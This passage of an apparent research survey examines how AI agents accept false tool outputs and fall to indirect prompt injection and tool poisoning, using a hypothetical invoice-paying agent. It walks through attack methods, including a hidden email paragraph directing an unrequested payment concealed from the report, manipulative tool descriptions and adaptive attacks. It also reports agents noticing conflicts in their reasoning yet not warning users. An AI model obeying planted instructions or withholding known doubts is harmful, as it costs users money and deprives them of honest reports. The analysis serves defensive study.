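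The experiment can't establish that models trust a number because it is labeled as a tool return, since the conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool and in how the exchange ran. In the tool condition, the system prompt told the agent to use the executor to solve the problem. An agent that reports the executor's output is arguably following that instruction, whereas a model that receives a number from a user can redo the calculation.

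Developers sometimes explicitly require agents to defer to their tools. The system prompt for ToolMaze, a test of tool-based workflows that appears in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), forbids the agent from replacing a tool result with its internal knowledge. The rule is a reasonable protection against invented facts, but it also requires the agent to accept a false result even when it could have given the right answer itself.

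### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents that adopt false content from a tool rarely tell the user that something looked wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 25,659 answers in which agents had adopted false content from search or the code executor, and found a warning in 4.2 per cent of them. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3 per cent of the search answers where it adopted an error. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate falls to 1.5 per cent.

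The agents had often noted the problem in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Two Qwen models from Alibaba make this text fully available. When the smaller one adopted a plausible error from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 per cent of cases and the correct value in 73.0 per cent, but its answers never warned the user. For the larger one, these figures were 96.0 and 64.2 per cent, and its answers warned the user in 6.9 per cent of cases. When the models adopted an error on search questions, the smaller one's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 49.9 per cent of cases and the larger one's in 59.3 per cent, but only one of their 1,401 answers warned the user.

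The rates for other models are less certain because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning. The two GPT models' summaries mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15 per cent of cases. The definition of a conflict was also broad enough to include remarks about formatting or rounding, but a trace that contains the correct value probably includes more than such a remark.

Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the returns were false, especially with the code executor. Rerunning the same code would have given the same wrong number, because the factor was fixed. But an agent could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1, which would have returned the factor itself.

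An agent that expresses doubt may still accept the error. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B hedged more after its first search, it was more likely to fail. The lack of warnings may matter more than the adoption rate to someone who sees only the final answer. If Harbour Design's agent noticed that a supplier record was old but reported only "paid", the employee would have no reason to ring the supplier.

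### When it is reasonable to trust the tool

People give agents search tools because models' memories are incomplete and out of date. Suppose the tool is right with probability t, the model's memory is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

P(tool is right) = t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

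If t = 0.99 and m = 0.55, the tool is right in 99 per cent of these conflicts. This value of m is about the average accuracy without search in the study by Yang and colleagues. Trusting the tool is the better choice whenever t is greater than m. But the corrupted runs contain only cases where the tool is wrong, so an agent that trusted the tool, as it should if the tool is reliable, would do badly in them.

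Some results fit this defence. Agents adopted false answers in 59.7 per cent of cases involving facts that never change and 76.6 per cent of those involving facts that change fast. Deferring to a search result is most reasonable for fast-changing facts, since a new result that contradicts an old memory is usually right.

The override rate is meant to meet the objection by counting only questions that the model can answer correctly, but it only partly succeeds. The agent lacks the answer key that researchers use to identify those questions, and it may have been right in two attempts out of three without much reason for confidence. Real code executors are also so reliable at arithmetic that a model with 93 per cent accuracy should normally prefer the executor's result to its own.

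Other findings are harder to defend as good judgement. Agents overrode correct answers about facts that never change almost as often (53.9 per cent) as those about facts that change fast (56.1 per cent). If they were weighing their memory against the likelihood that a fact had changed, the first rate should be far lower. General trust in search also can't justify naming "11" as the chancellor of Germany. Even an agent with good reason to follow the tool can tell the user about a conflict it has noticed.

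Whether a tool is worth having depends on how often it fails and on what the model can do without it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 65.8 in the test by Zhang, Wan and colleagues with sound search results, 52.7 with no evidence, and 2.8 when every search returned off-target paragraphs. If c is the share of questions on which the tool fails in this persistent way, the tool stops helping when

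65.8(1 − c) + 2.8c = 52.7

which gives c ≈ 0.21. For Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 in the same three conditions, c is about 0.56. The stronger model gains less from search because it already knows more, so it takes fewer bad returns to wipe out the gain. Both thresholds are far above the 1 per cent assumed in the earlier examples, which supports the case for tools that only look things up.

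### What the tested remedies gain and cost

Yang and colleagues first tried adding one of three instructions to the system prompt. One was to compare each return with the agent's prior knowledge. Another was to check a conflicting return in a substantially different way, such as with a new query or another method of calculation. The third was to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows accuracy when returns were correct and adoption when they contained plausible errors, both averaged over six models.

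| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

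The instruction to verify strikes the best balance, because it reduces the adoption of errors with all three tools and barely lowers accuracy. Agents given this instruction still adopted 70 per cent of plausible search errors. Verification was hard in the search test because no query could lead to a sound source.

The effects vary widely by model, which the averages don't show. Verification cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false calculations from 60.4 to 31.3 per cent, while the rate for Google's Gemma-4-31B stayed at about 20 per cent. The comparison instruction reduced Qwen3-30B's search accuracy from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent but barely changed that of the other five models. A developer would need to test such an instruction on the model they plan to use.

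Tool providers could attach a reliability label to each result. When Yang and colleagues told agents to consider such labels, the agents adopted false search results 70.3 per cent of the time when the label was "low" and 74.9 per cent when it was "high", compared with 75.4 per cent when there was no label. Without the instruction, the labels had no statistically significant average effect.

In this experiment, agents still adopted the tool's result 71.5 per cent of the time when its reliability score was 0.10. If the score is the probability that the result is right, and the model is right half the time without search, then by the formula above the tool should be right in only one conflict in ten. The model must have had no better answer on some of these questions, and the label didn't define what the score measured. Even so, agents that weighed reliability rationally should have responded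 far more strongly to the score.

Further training produced little improvement. Yang and colleagues tried several methods, including showing models examples of successful runs, training them to prefer an answer that resists a false return over one that adopts it, and rewarding correct answers. The preference method lowered adoption of false returns in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. With the example method, accuracy with correct returns fell by 11.0 points and adoption of false ones rose by 12.1 in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model. The experiments used at most a few hundred examples or questions for each method, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve by training against false returns on a large scale.

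The last remedy, activation steering, changes the numbers inside a model while it generates text. A simple classifier could use these numbers to distinguish correct from corrupted code outputs almost perfectly, even when the agent accepted both. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the average difference in these numbers between the two cases and added it during generation. At a low strength, this reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58 to 45 per cent and raised its accuracy with false returns from 23 to 29 per cent. At the highest strength, adoption fell to 3 per cent, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100 to 10 per cent.

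An agent that rejects a false result still has to find the right answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that accepted search results only if repeated queries returned consistent results. In a heavily corrupted setting, the filter rejected nearly all the corrupted results for Qwen2.5-7B, but the final answers improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made the final answers worse.

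This limit applies especially to private information. Harbour Design's agent has no memory of Northfield Paper's account number, so telling it to compare the record with what it already knows would achieve nothing. It needs to check a second source or stop and ask.

### From a false return to a wrong action

Yang and colleagues measured answers, and none of their three tools could send money or delete a file. Their results are therefore evidence about how likely an agent is to adopt a false value, but they don't show how likely it is to act on one. An agent might take more care before making a payment than before answering a quiz question, or it might make the payment without rechecking the value.

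Some studies follow an error through the later steps of a task. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut off recorded runs partway, inserted one faulty tool call, and let the agent continue. When the call lacked an argument, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. When the call had a wrong value, it fell by 13.0 points, from 62.7 to 49.7 per cent. GPT-4o's rate fell by 2.2 and 2.4 points respectively. Larger models usually corrected errors of form, such as a missing argument. A wrong value can produce a normal-looking result that answers the wrong question, and Xiong and colleagues report that agents tended to trust the result and carry on.

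Success rates also fell when the tools and their arguments had no descriptions, from 64.9 to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from 62.0 to 56.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. All these models are now old, and newer ones may recover better.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten recent models, using nine workflows from online retail. They studied "silent errors", plausible but wrong values that arrive without an error message. In their example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After a software update, the profile tool labels the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports", and later steps use that label.

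One study stopped agent workflows at 167 chosen points and gave the agent a history containing the correct value, a silent error or a visible failure. Silent errors roughly halved the success rate and were consistently harder to handle than visible failures. This gives developers a reason to make a tool report a failure when its result is doubtful, rather than return its best guess.

The agents in this test could get a correct value by calling the original tool again. Many did not notice the error, some noticed it but did not call the tool again, and some called it again but did not use the corrected value in their final answer. Adding a "State Checker" made agents notice errors and call the tool again more often, but improved final success only slightly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues excluded out-of-date values from the test because an agent cannot recognise them without dated evidence. Harbour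 Design's agent had such evidence in the date on the supplier record. The test also replaced steps that had outside effects with harmless stand-ins, so it shows how errors spread through a workflow but not how often they lead to a real change.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a false error leads to a state-changing action in a simulated payment app. An agent has to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment, to Alex, goes through, but the app returns a server error. In one run, the agent checks the account, sees that Alex has the money and pays the other seven. In another, it sends the payments again before checking, and Alex receives $400. Knowledge from training couldn't expose the false error, because it concerned the agent's own action. Two runs can't show how common the mistake is, but the outcome in these two depended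 on whether the agent checked the account before resending. The app would have returned the same error if the payment had failed, and resending it would then have been correct.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) criticises common agent tests for assuming that a tool's response matches what happened. A test can also miss the damage when its scoring is too narrow. The evaluator in the payment task checked who received money and whether each payment was for $200. Alex's second payment met both conditions, so the evaluator did not detect the loss.

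## When the text an agent reads contains instructions

An agent that uses a wrong account number is still trying to pay the invoice its user asked it to pay. But someone who controls part of what the agent reads can also try to give it a different task, by planting a command where it expects information. If the agent obeys, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when attacks were usually direct, with a person typing text into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the user is normally the victim and may never see the planted text.

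### Why a model can take data for a command

A programmer who stores a customer's name in a database can send the command and the name separately. The database then handles the name purely as data, even if somebody has entered a command as their name. A language model has no such second channel. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, write the agent's choice of tool call as

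y = F(q, C)

where q is the user's request and C is the material that outside sources have added to the context. An attacker who controls part of C inserts a passage m, and the attack succeeds if m changes y to a call that the attacker wants. The model receives q and C as one sequence of tokens.

Inside the model, planted text competes with the user's request through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. A model has many attention heads, spread over its layers. In one head, the weight that token i gives to token j is

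Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(Qᵢ · Kⱼ / √d)

Qᵢ and Kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from tokens i and j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so more weight on a sentence in an email leaves less for everything else, including the user's request. The formula has no term for who wrote token j. The labels on messages can influence Kⱼ, but only through a learned tendency that may fail on an unusual passage.

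Gao and colleagues found that during a successful attack, the model's attention peaked on the tool it called, the user's request and the planted instruction. They trained a detector on such patterns and tested it on ten agent set-ups. It caught 93.4 per cent of unauthorised calls and raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of the others. These rates are good for research but less so for daily use, because if one call in 1,000 followed a planted instruction, only about one alarm in 73 would be genuine. The detector also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

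Ordinary documents contain instructions that an agent needs, such as a supplier's request to quote the invoice number or a website's request for a verification code. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by having the agent ignore every instruction outside the user's message. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request. A later section covers how developers train models to rank instructions.

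### One injection in the invoice example

Suppose a thief gets into Northfield Paper's mailbox and sends Harbour Design the September invoice with an extra paragraph in white type on a white background. An employee who opens the email sees a normal invoice, but `search_email` returns the full text. In the hidden paragraph, the thief poses as Harbour Design's own finance department, claims that a second balance is payable to another account, and asks the agent to pay it in the same session and leave the payment out of the closing report.

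When the model produces its next step, its context contains the developer's rule to pay only what the user asks for, the employee's request, and this paragraph. The rule is clear, and a well-trained model will probably follow it. If the model follows the paragraph instead, it pays Northfield's EUR 4,800 as requested and then calls `send_payment` again with the thief's account and amount. Both calls match the tool's schema, so the harness executes both. The agent then correctly reports that invoice 2041 is paid.

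| Content of the email | What the agent does if it accepts the content | What could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct invoice | One payment to the right account | No fault |
| False bank details | One payment to the wrong account | A telephone call to the supplier |
| Planted instruction | The requested payment and a second one that nobody requested | Comparing each payment with the user's request |

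The false bank details corrupt one argument of a call the agent was going to make anyway. An attacker who plants an instruction can choose the tool, the arguments and the number of calls, within the agent's permissions. The two problems also need different checks. Looking up a second source helps with a claim but not with a command, which is neither true nor false. A filter that strips out commands would leave false bank details untouched. Some messages have features of both. For example, "our bank details have changed" is a claim, but it works like a request to send money elsewhere.

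Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response. An attack that also shapes this response can therefore succeed without the user learning of it.

### From demonstrations to benchmarks

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023. They showed that planted text could redirect Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, as well as code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made the chatbot try to coax personal details out of its user. The paper described what attackers might do, such as commit fraud or spread malware, but did not measure how often the attacks worked.

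A year later, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such attacks succeed. It paired each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. In 510 cases the instruction aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, which takes a single tool call. In the other 544 it aimed at data theft, which requires the agent to fetch private information and then send it to the attacker. An agent can only do this if it has Willison's "lethal trifecta" of capabilities. The researchers simulated the tool returns, allowed one attempt per case and kept the attacks fixed. GPT-4, running in the ReAct style, followed the attacker's instruction in 24 per cent of cases. The rate nearly doubled when the researchers put a stock passage before the instruction, urging the model to drop its earlier instructions.

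*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, replaced the simulated returns with working software, so that an agent could carry out a whole task and the researchers could inspect the resulting state. It has 97 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 629 attack cases, according to Zhang and Lu's *ATrust* (2026). It measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

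Attack success means little without the scores for usefulness, because an agent that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Zhang and Lu combine the two kinds of score into a distance from the ideal agent:

distance = √(ASR² + (1 − UA)²)

ASR is the attack success rate, and UA is the share of tasks the agent completes under attack. An agent that refuses everything has an ASR of 0, a UA of 0 and a distance of 1. In one of the paper's tests with GPT-4o-mini, the paper's own defence cut attack success from 50.19 to 3.61 per cent, but the agent completed only 46.2 per cent of its tasks under attack. That gives a distance of about 0.54, nearly all of it due to unfinished tasks.

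Defences reduce an agent's usefulness more when the data contains instructions that the agent needs. AgentDyn is a newer test with 60 longer tasks of this kind. Zhang and Lu report that agents completed none of them with CaMeL, a defence that works outside the model (described in a later section). With GPT-4o, Zhang and Lu's own defence let through 4.37 per cent of attacks, compared with 37.8 per cent without a defence, and raised the share of completed tasks by 10 percentage points. Those attacks came from the benchmark and did not adapt to the defence.

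### Why fixed attack sets overstate safety

A fixed set contains only attacks that somebody wrote before the test. A developer can train a model on them, or tune a filter to their wording, without making the agent much safer against a new one. In symbols, a test on a set S estimates the average success of the attacks in S, while an attacker looks for the single passage m that works best among all possible passages:

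average of success(m) over S ≤ maximum of success(m) over all m

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates close to zero. The researchers let the attacker know the defence and revise each attempt based on the response. Using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human contestants, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

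Collecting more attacks does not necessarily protect agents from being hijacked. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and in which a large collection of attacks could be the same one repeated many times.

Fixed tests are still useful because they take few resources to run and let researchers put two models through exactly the same attacks. The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Adaptive tests give the attacker feedback that a real attacker may not get. The thief who writes to Harbour Design doesn't see the agent's reasoning, and a strange email may alert somebody. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the same model and send only an email that worked there.

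Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to send an attack, watch the response and try again. It succeeded in 84 per cent of held-out scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share of them. OpenAI also tested it on an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

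### Rates for recent models

OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks, but in tests indirect injections succeed far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, which can arrive through emails, web pages, files, code or tool responses. Both figures are shares of attempts, and OpenAI's update does not give the number of attempts allowed in each scenario. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that 2.87 per cent of indirect attacks and 0.01 per cent of direct ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, a newer model. The drop from 3.77 to 2.87 per cent is weak evidence of progress because it is unclear whether the indirect attackers in these two tests adapted.

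Anthropic publishes separate rates for coding, desktop control and browsing. The figures in the table come from its post on browser defences and from accounts of its system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) in VentureBeat and in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). "Safeguards" here means extra software around the model, such as filters.

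| Claude model | What the agent used | Attempts | Attacker adapts? | Success, model alone | Success with safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Up to 100 per environment; rate per attack | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding tools | 200 | Unclear | 0% | Not needed | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 1 | Unclear | 17.8% | Unclear | VentureBeat |
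| Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 200 | Unclear | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding tools | 1 | Yes | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% | Unclear | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | Unclear | Schneier on Security |

The rows are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding, yet 7 per cent of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The two figures alone don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the attacks or tasks had become harder. The denominators also differ. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of another Anthropic card, gives Opus 4.6 an attack success rate of 80.41 per cent in browsing without safeguards, ten times the rate for Opus 4.5 in the table. It also reports one success in 148 for the newer Mythos Preview, so its rates appear to count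 scenarios in which some attack worked, while the Opus 4.5 rate counts individual attacks.

Small samples limit even the best results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a browser across 129 scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3 per cent per scenario, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still record no successes about one time in 20. However, the fall from 80.41 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.68 per cent for Mythos Preview is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent tests were in resistance to injection, across coding, desktop and browser use.

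The most direct comparison between companies is the test by Gray Swan, a security firm, because all the models faced the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 per cent and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. Anthropic published these figures in the card for its own model, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

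The recent rates available for Google's models come from outside the company. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a table of results from a test called LivePI, lists 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7 for Opus 4.6. The table doesn't give the number of attempts or the tools. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that attacks succeeded on the best models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells risk assessments of AI products, so its claim also needs independent confirmation.

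Open competitions let thousands of people look for weaknesses that a company's own testers might miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. The attackers could adapt their methods and keep trying, and the agents had tools suited to 44 scenarios. The total includes both direct attacks and instructions planted in text the agents read, and the models are now old.

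An agent that does well in a security test can still be vulnerable to attacks by one person. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks. It reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then made a small number of targeted attempts and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of them.

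### From one attempt to many

The formula for errors over a long run also applies to repeated attacks. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The formula can be checked against the published rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 below come from another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

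| Model and test | Measured, one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Persistence pays in every row, though less than the formula predicts. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63 per cent of the Opus 4.5 scenarios are vulnerable, with each attempt succeeding 7.5 per cent of the time, and that the rest never give way. The average for one attempt is then 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7 per cent. For ten attempts the model predicts

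0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34 per cent

which is close to the measured 33.6. A simple model with two adjustable numbers can fit three results by luck, but it suggests a different reading of the 4.7 per cent. An attacker who can pick the scenario, or who happens to face a vulnerable one, has far better odds than the average implies.

Direct attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker has several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a study of 15 models in which an attacker could rephrase requests and build on earlier replies. Using several turns instead of one raised the success rate from about 18 to 73 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25 per cent against GPT-5.4. All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted attacks better over several turns than in one. Text in an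 email can't respond to a refusal, so an attacker using email would have to send another.

One planted page can also reach many agents. If Opus 5's 0.2 per cent rate applied to every reading, an attack on a page that agents read 10,000 times would succeed about 20 times. The successes might cluster, because agents running the same model on similar tasks are likely to react similarly to the same text.

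### Planted instructions on the open web

Laboratory rates don't measure how often agents encounter such text. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and checked the remaining cases by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

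The genuine cases included pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone, and site owners' guidance on how to summarise a page. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. Other sites tried to keep agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and these looked like experiments. Some pages contained commands to delete a visitor's files, which Google considered unlikely to work. The 32 per cent rise in malicious cases that SC Media reported comes from this study. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

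Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or one page in about 124,000. Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the instructions, and only 1.8 per cent came from visitors' comments. Further cases from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400. Fifty-four templates covered 95 per cent of these, and the most common was just a request for random numbers. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

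Khodayari and colleagues then tried the instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The models only summarised pages, a task that involved no payments or file deletions, and the planted text did not adapt. Smaller models complied in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structural markings, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. A developer who strips a page down to plain text to save tokens may therefore remove cues that help the model recognise a hidden comment.

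These results support the view that the threat still consists mostly of experiments and demonstrations. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once every three and a half years, and would probably ignore it. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it could leak data without any action by the user. The flaw shows what an attacker could do with a commercial product, but it is not in itself evidence that anyone stole data.

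There is also evidence of criminal intent. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through a payment service. Unit 42, which sells protection against such attacks, calls this active weaponisation, but it knows of no confirmed case of the advertising trick succeeding against a review system in real use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published its own findings in the same week as Google. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

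Both web surveys probably undercount the most dangerous attacks. Both relied on searches for known phrases, and a passage that imitates an ordinary notice from a finance department may not contain any of them. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media, and victims may not report an injection if the agent has hidden it from them. The surveys therefore can't rule out serious attacks, but these gaps are not evidence that such attacks are common. The evidence shows attempted fraud on live websites and attacks that work reliably in laboratories, but no documented pattern of large losses.

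Google expects that connection to come because attackers weigh the effort of an attack against what they stand to gain. Until recently, a hijacked system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. More capable agents are worth more to an attacker, and attackers can use their own agents to write and test planted text with less effort. Attackers also choose where to plant their text, so for Harbour Design, the rate of one page in 124,000 matters much less than whether a thief knows that the firm lets an agent read and pay its invoices.

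## Misleading tools and forged tool calls

The context of Harbour Design's agent contains descriptions of its tools before the agent opens any emails. Whoever supplies a tool writes its description, and with MCP that can be a stranger. The agent also relies on its harness to run only the calls that the model has made. A misleading description, or a call the model didn't make, can misdirect a payment even when every email and database entry is correct.

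### How wording sways the choice of tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a provider can get a tool used more often just by rewording its description. They took test cases that each had one user request and one suitable tool, then added a second tool with the same function and arguments but an edited description.

Even when the two tools had identical descriptions, their order strongly affected which one the models used. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every case in both orders. The table shows how many times more often each model correctly used the edited tool than the original.

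| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is the most effective function and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says it is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Combines several edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini was the most easily influenced by the claim that a tool was the most effective. It correctly used the tool with that claim in 87.2 per cent of cases and the original tool in none.

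The edits hardly changed how often the models completed the task, because both tools did the same thing. The experiment therefore measures how much descriptions influence the choice of tool, which would cause harm only if the favoured tool were worse, more expensive or hostile. Some of this sensitivity is useful, since an agent should prefer a well-described tool, and MCP's own guidance recommends usage examples. But nothing ties a description to what the tool's code does, so the model can't check whether the description is accurate. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving models a record of how each tool has behaved for other agents. That would be harder to fake than a description, although an attacker's tool could behave well until it had built up a good record.

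Wang's University of Maryland thesis, *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (2025), reports the same experiments, so it adds no independent confirmation. *ToolTweak* (2025) provides some. Its automated rewriting of names and descriptions raised a tool's selection rate from around 20 per cent to as high as 81 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions and filtering out unusual text both reduced the bias. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found that models favoured some tools over equivalent ones, in tests using synthetic English queries and tools from a single marketplace. All this work dates from 2025, and newer models may respond differently to claims in tool descriptions.

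Tool descriptions can mislead without anyone intending it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a study of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, in which 97.1 per cent of the descriptions had at least one quality problem.

### Descriptions that give orders

A hostile provider can also put instructions in a tool's description. The description stays in the context while the agent works, so it can influence calls to other tools. Suppose Harbour Design adds a currency converter whose description tells the agent to send the supplier list to the converter's owner before any payment. The agent might send the list when it pays an invoice, even if it never uses the converter. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, trace this attack, known as tool poisoning, to a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. They also cite a version that succeeded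 in 84.2 per cent of cases even though the agent never called the poisoned tool.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether the software around the model offers any protection. They ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models on 12 frameworks, which are ready-made code that developers use to build a harness (they counted OpenAI's plain API as one). Each agent was connected to a legitimate MCP server and a malicious one, and a separate server recorded whether stolen data arrived.

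The attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of cases, but the evidence for success varied. In 64.9 per cent of the successes, the agent issued a call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0 per cent, it also contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1 per cent, a secret was confirmed to have arrived there. Theft was therefore confirmed in about 2.8 per cent of all cases.

How often the attacks succeeded depended far more on the model than on the framework. Rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks fell between 23 and 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others had lower rates because their designs happened to block some attacks. Pydantic AI (16.6 per cent) rejects duplicate tool names, and AG2 (4.6 per cent) restricts how tools run. An audit of the code found no deliberate defence in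 any of the frameworks. A scanner that searched tool descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also 7.2 per cent of harmless descriptions.

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the description as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

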